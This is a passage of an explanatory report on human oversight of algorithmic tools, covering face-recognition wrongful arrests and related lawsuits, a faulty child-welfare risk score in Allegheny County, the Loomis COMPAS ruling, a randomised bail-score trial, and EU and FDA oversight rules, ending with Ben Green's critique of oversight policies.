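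The cases also don't show whether face recognition makes wrongful arrests more common overall. Detectives made mistakes before they had the software, and more than a quarter of US exonerations since 1989 involved mistaken witnesses. A fair comparison would follow similar investigations, with and without a face search, until someone established who committed each crime. The known cases do show that some officers arrested people on a match alone despite a written rule against it.

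### Lawsuits that give the rule some force

Detroit paid $300,000 in 2024 to settle a suit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested. The settlement requires officers to find independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone identified by AI. It also bars them from going straight from a face match to a photo line-up, which addresses the double counting in the Gatlin case. The required audit of earlier cases could supply some of the missing numbers.

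More suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported one in June against several law enforcement agencies. A Tennessee woman sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million in September, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) explains that a case in Reno depends largely on how the department trained its officers.

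In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from many personal lawsuits. The man who sued had shown that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque.

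The detective works in Florence, where department policy already treated matches only as leads, according to the complaint. The Post had earlier found four arrests there made without independent confirmation, and the local prosecutor had defended letting officers "use common sense". The ruling only allows the suit to continue, and other courts don't have to follow it. But it suggests that officers who ignore the rule could be personally liable, which they may not be under an internal policy alone.

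### Call workers who saw the wrong score

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse need an investigation, with help from a tool that gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

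After the tool's launch in 2016, a fault caused it to miscalculate some inputs, often by recording zero where a family had a history. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

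| What the worker saw | Share of calls sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was right or should have been lower | About 30% |

Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. They were better at spotting families whose risk the tool had understated, and investigated those calls about twice as often as others with the same displayed score. Their decisions followed the tool's correct scores more closely after its launch than before, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

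The workers may never have suspected a fault. They heard the call and could search hundreds of items of county data, including the correct family history. A worker who read about several earlier investigations would have had a reason to worry whatever the score was.

The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. The tool showed no inputs or explanation. The researchers say that displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

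A high override rate doesn't show that the overrides were right. The study counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, but the correct calculation could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. The researchers therefore looked at what happened after investigations. Among calls with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers accepted for services more than half of the cases whose scores had been understated, compared with 15% of the others. That supports the decisions to investigate. There is no similar check on the calls workers screened out, so the study can't show how many overrides left a child at risk.

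### Written warnings for judges

In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. His pre-sentence report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The report stated that such scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless used the scores to argue for a sentence, and the judge cited them, along with the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation.

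Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the scores within limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

The court required every report containing a COMPAS score to carry written warnings:

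- The company keeps its method secret.
- The scores describe groups, not particular individuals.
- Some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge can learn from these warnings to be careful, but not how much weight to give a score. The judge would learn more from the share of people with that score who reoffended, especially if the figure came from Wisconsin. The warning about groups is also less informative than it sounds, because every calibrated probability, including a 90% chance of cancer on a scan, describes a group.

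The requirement for independent reasons is hard to meet when a tool and its user rely on the same facts. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had also read. The judge said the score had "reinforced" a conclusion based partly on that history. If the score mostly summarised the same facts, it made the judge more confident without adding much information.

The supreme court upheld the sentence even though the judge had not seen the full set of warnings. It accepted the judge's later statement that the sentence would have been the same without the score. Nobody can test such a statement, and a person who has already seen a score may not know how much it influenced them. One concurring justice tried to tighten the rule by letting judges "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Another would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record,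 which would at least have given an appeal court something to examine.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

An experiment can measure how much a score influences a judge without relying on the judge's own account. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied first court appearances in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release someone on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, and a set of rules turns those scores into a recommendation.

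Staff calculated the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The judge also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. The table uses counts from 1,891 cases in a 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues.

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge didn't see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
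|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge more likely to impose cash bail when it was recommended and less likely when it was not. These effects cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

The trial also shows why override rates are hard to interpret. The judge went against 24% of the recommendations that were visible, but the judge's decisions also differed from 30% of the recommendations that the judge never saw. Most of the disagreement would probably have occurred without any scrutiny of the tool, and seeing the recommendations reduced it by about six points.

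It is harder to measure whether the judge's decisions improved, because nobody can observe what a person required to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem, since the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime if released. If more people in one group received signature bonds and stayed out of trouble, fewer people in that group must have received cash bail unnecessarily. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups even though they can't count all the errors in either.

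In the preliminary data, 22.4% of people in the group without the tool received a signature bond and were later linked to a new crime, compared with 21.3% in the group with it. Another 52.4% and 53.1%, respectively, received a signature bond and were not linked to a new crime. Together, these differences amount to 1.7 points fewer errors with the tool, but the margin of error is roughly seven points either way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a more refined analysis and also found no significant improvement, nor any sign that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to override.

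The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. The researchers estimate that following it every time would probably have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did. The judge therefore protected people from the tool's harsh recommendations, but mostly by using the same judgement as in cases without the tool.

These are interim results from one county, and the full trial may change them. A wider review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

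### Rules that apply across many tools

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of all systems the law classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second check helps less if both people compare the same two photos, since a close lookalike may fool them both. Article 26 is closer to the American rule about leads. When police search recorded footage for a face, they may not rely on the match alone to make a decision that harms someone legally.

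None of this applies yet, because lawmakers postponed the requirements in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists law enforcement tools in the first group and medical devices in the second.

The United States uses a similar idea to decide which medical software to regulate as a device. Under federal law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers to explain the software's inputs, logic and limitations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however well its developers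 explain it, so a breast screening AI is still a device.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that a single specific answer could encourage automation bias more than a list of options. The 2026 revision lets some software give one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Both versions concern what a clinician is able to review and don't address whether clinicians actually review it.

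### Do such rules make matters worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people judging when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do badly. Even if the oversight doesn't work, the policy makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt and lets an agency or a developer blame the person who made the final decision.

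Loomis fits much of this argument. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use, partly because judges would know about those doubts. It then upheld a sentence from a judge who hadn't received the warnings. The face recognition cases fit too. A department can buy software, write a rule that a match is only a lead, and blame a detective when an arrest goes wrong, even if it never checked whether detectives followed the rule.

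The best reply is that people sometimes do scrutinize the output, and removing them could be worse. Allegheny's workers investigated many families whose risk the tool had understated, and the Dane County judge was less likely to require bail unnecessarily than if he had followed the tool's recommendations. A rule also gives an injured person something to enforce. Osorio, who sued in Kentucky, would have had a weaker case against the detective without a requirement for independent evidence.

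Green's proposal is compatible with much of this reply because it doesn't require automating the decision. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approved its use. The agency would bear the burden of proof before anyone was harmed, whereas a lawsuit comes after an arrest and helps only those who learn what happened.

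The evidence from Allegheny would support keeping experienced workers who have full access to the records, but it wouldn't justify showing the same score to new staff who see nothing else. A police department could meet Green's standard by logging every face search, the independent evidence that officers found and the outcome of the case. Supervisors could then refuse to seek a warrant when officers had logged no independent evidence, and outsiders would finally have the total number of searches, which they need to calculate how often searches lead to each outcome.
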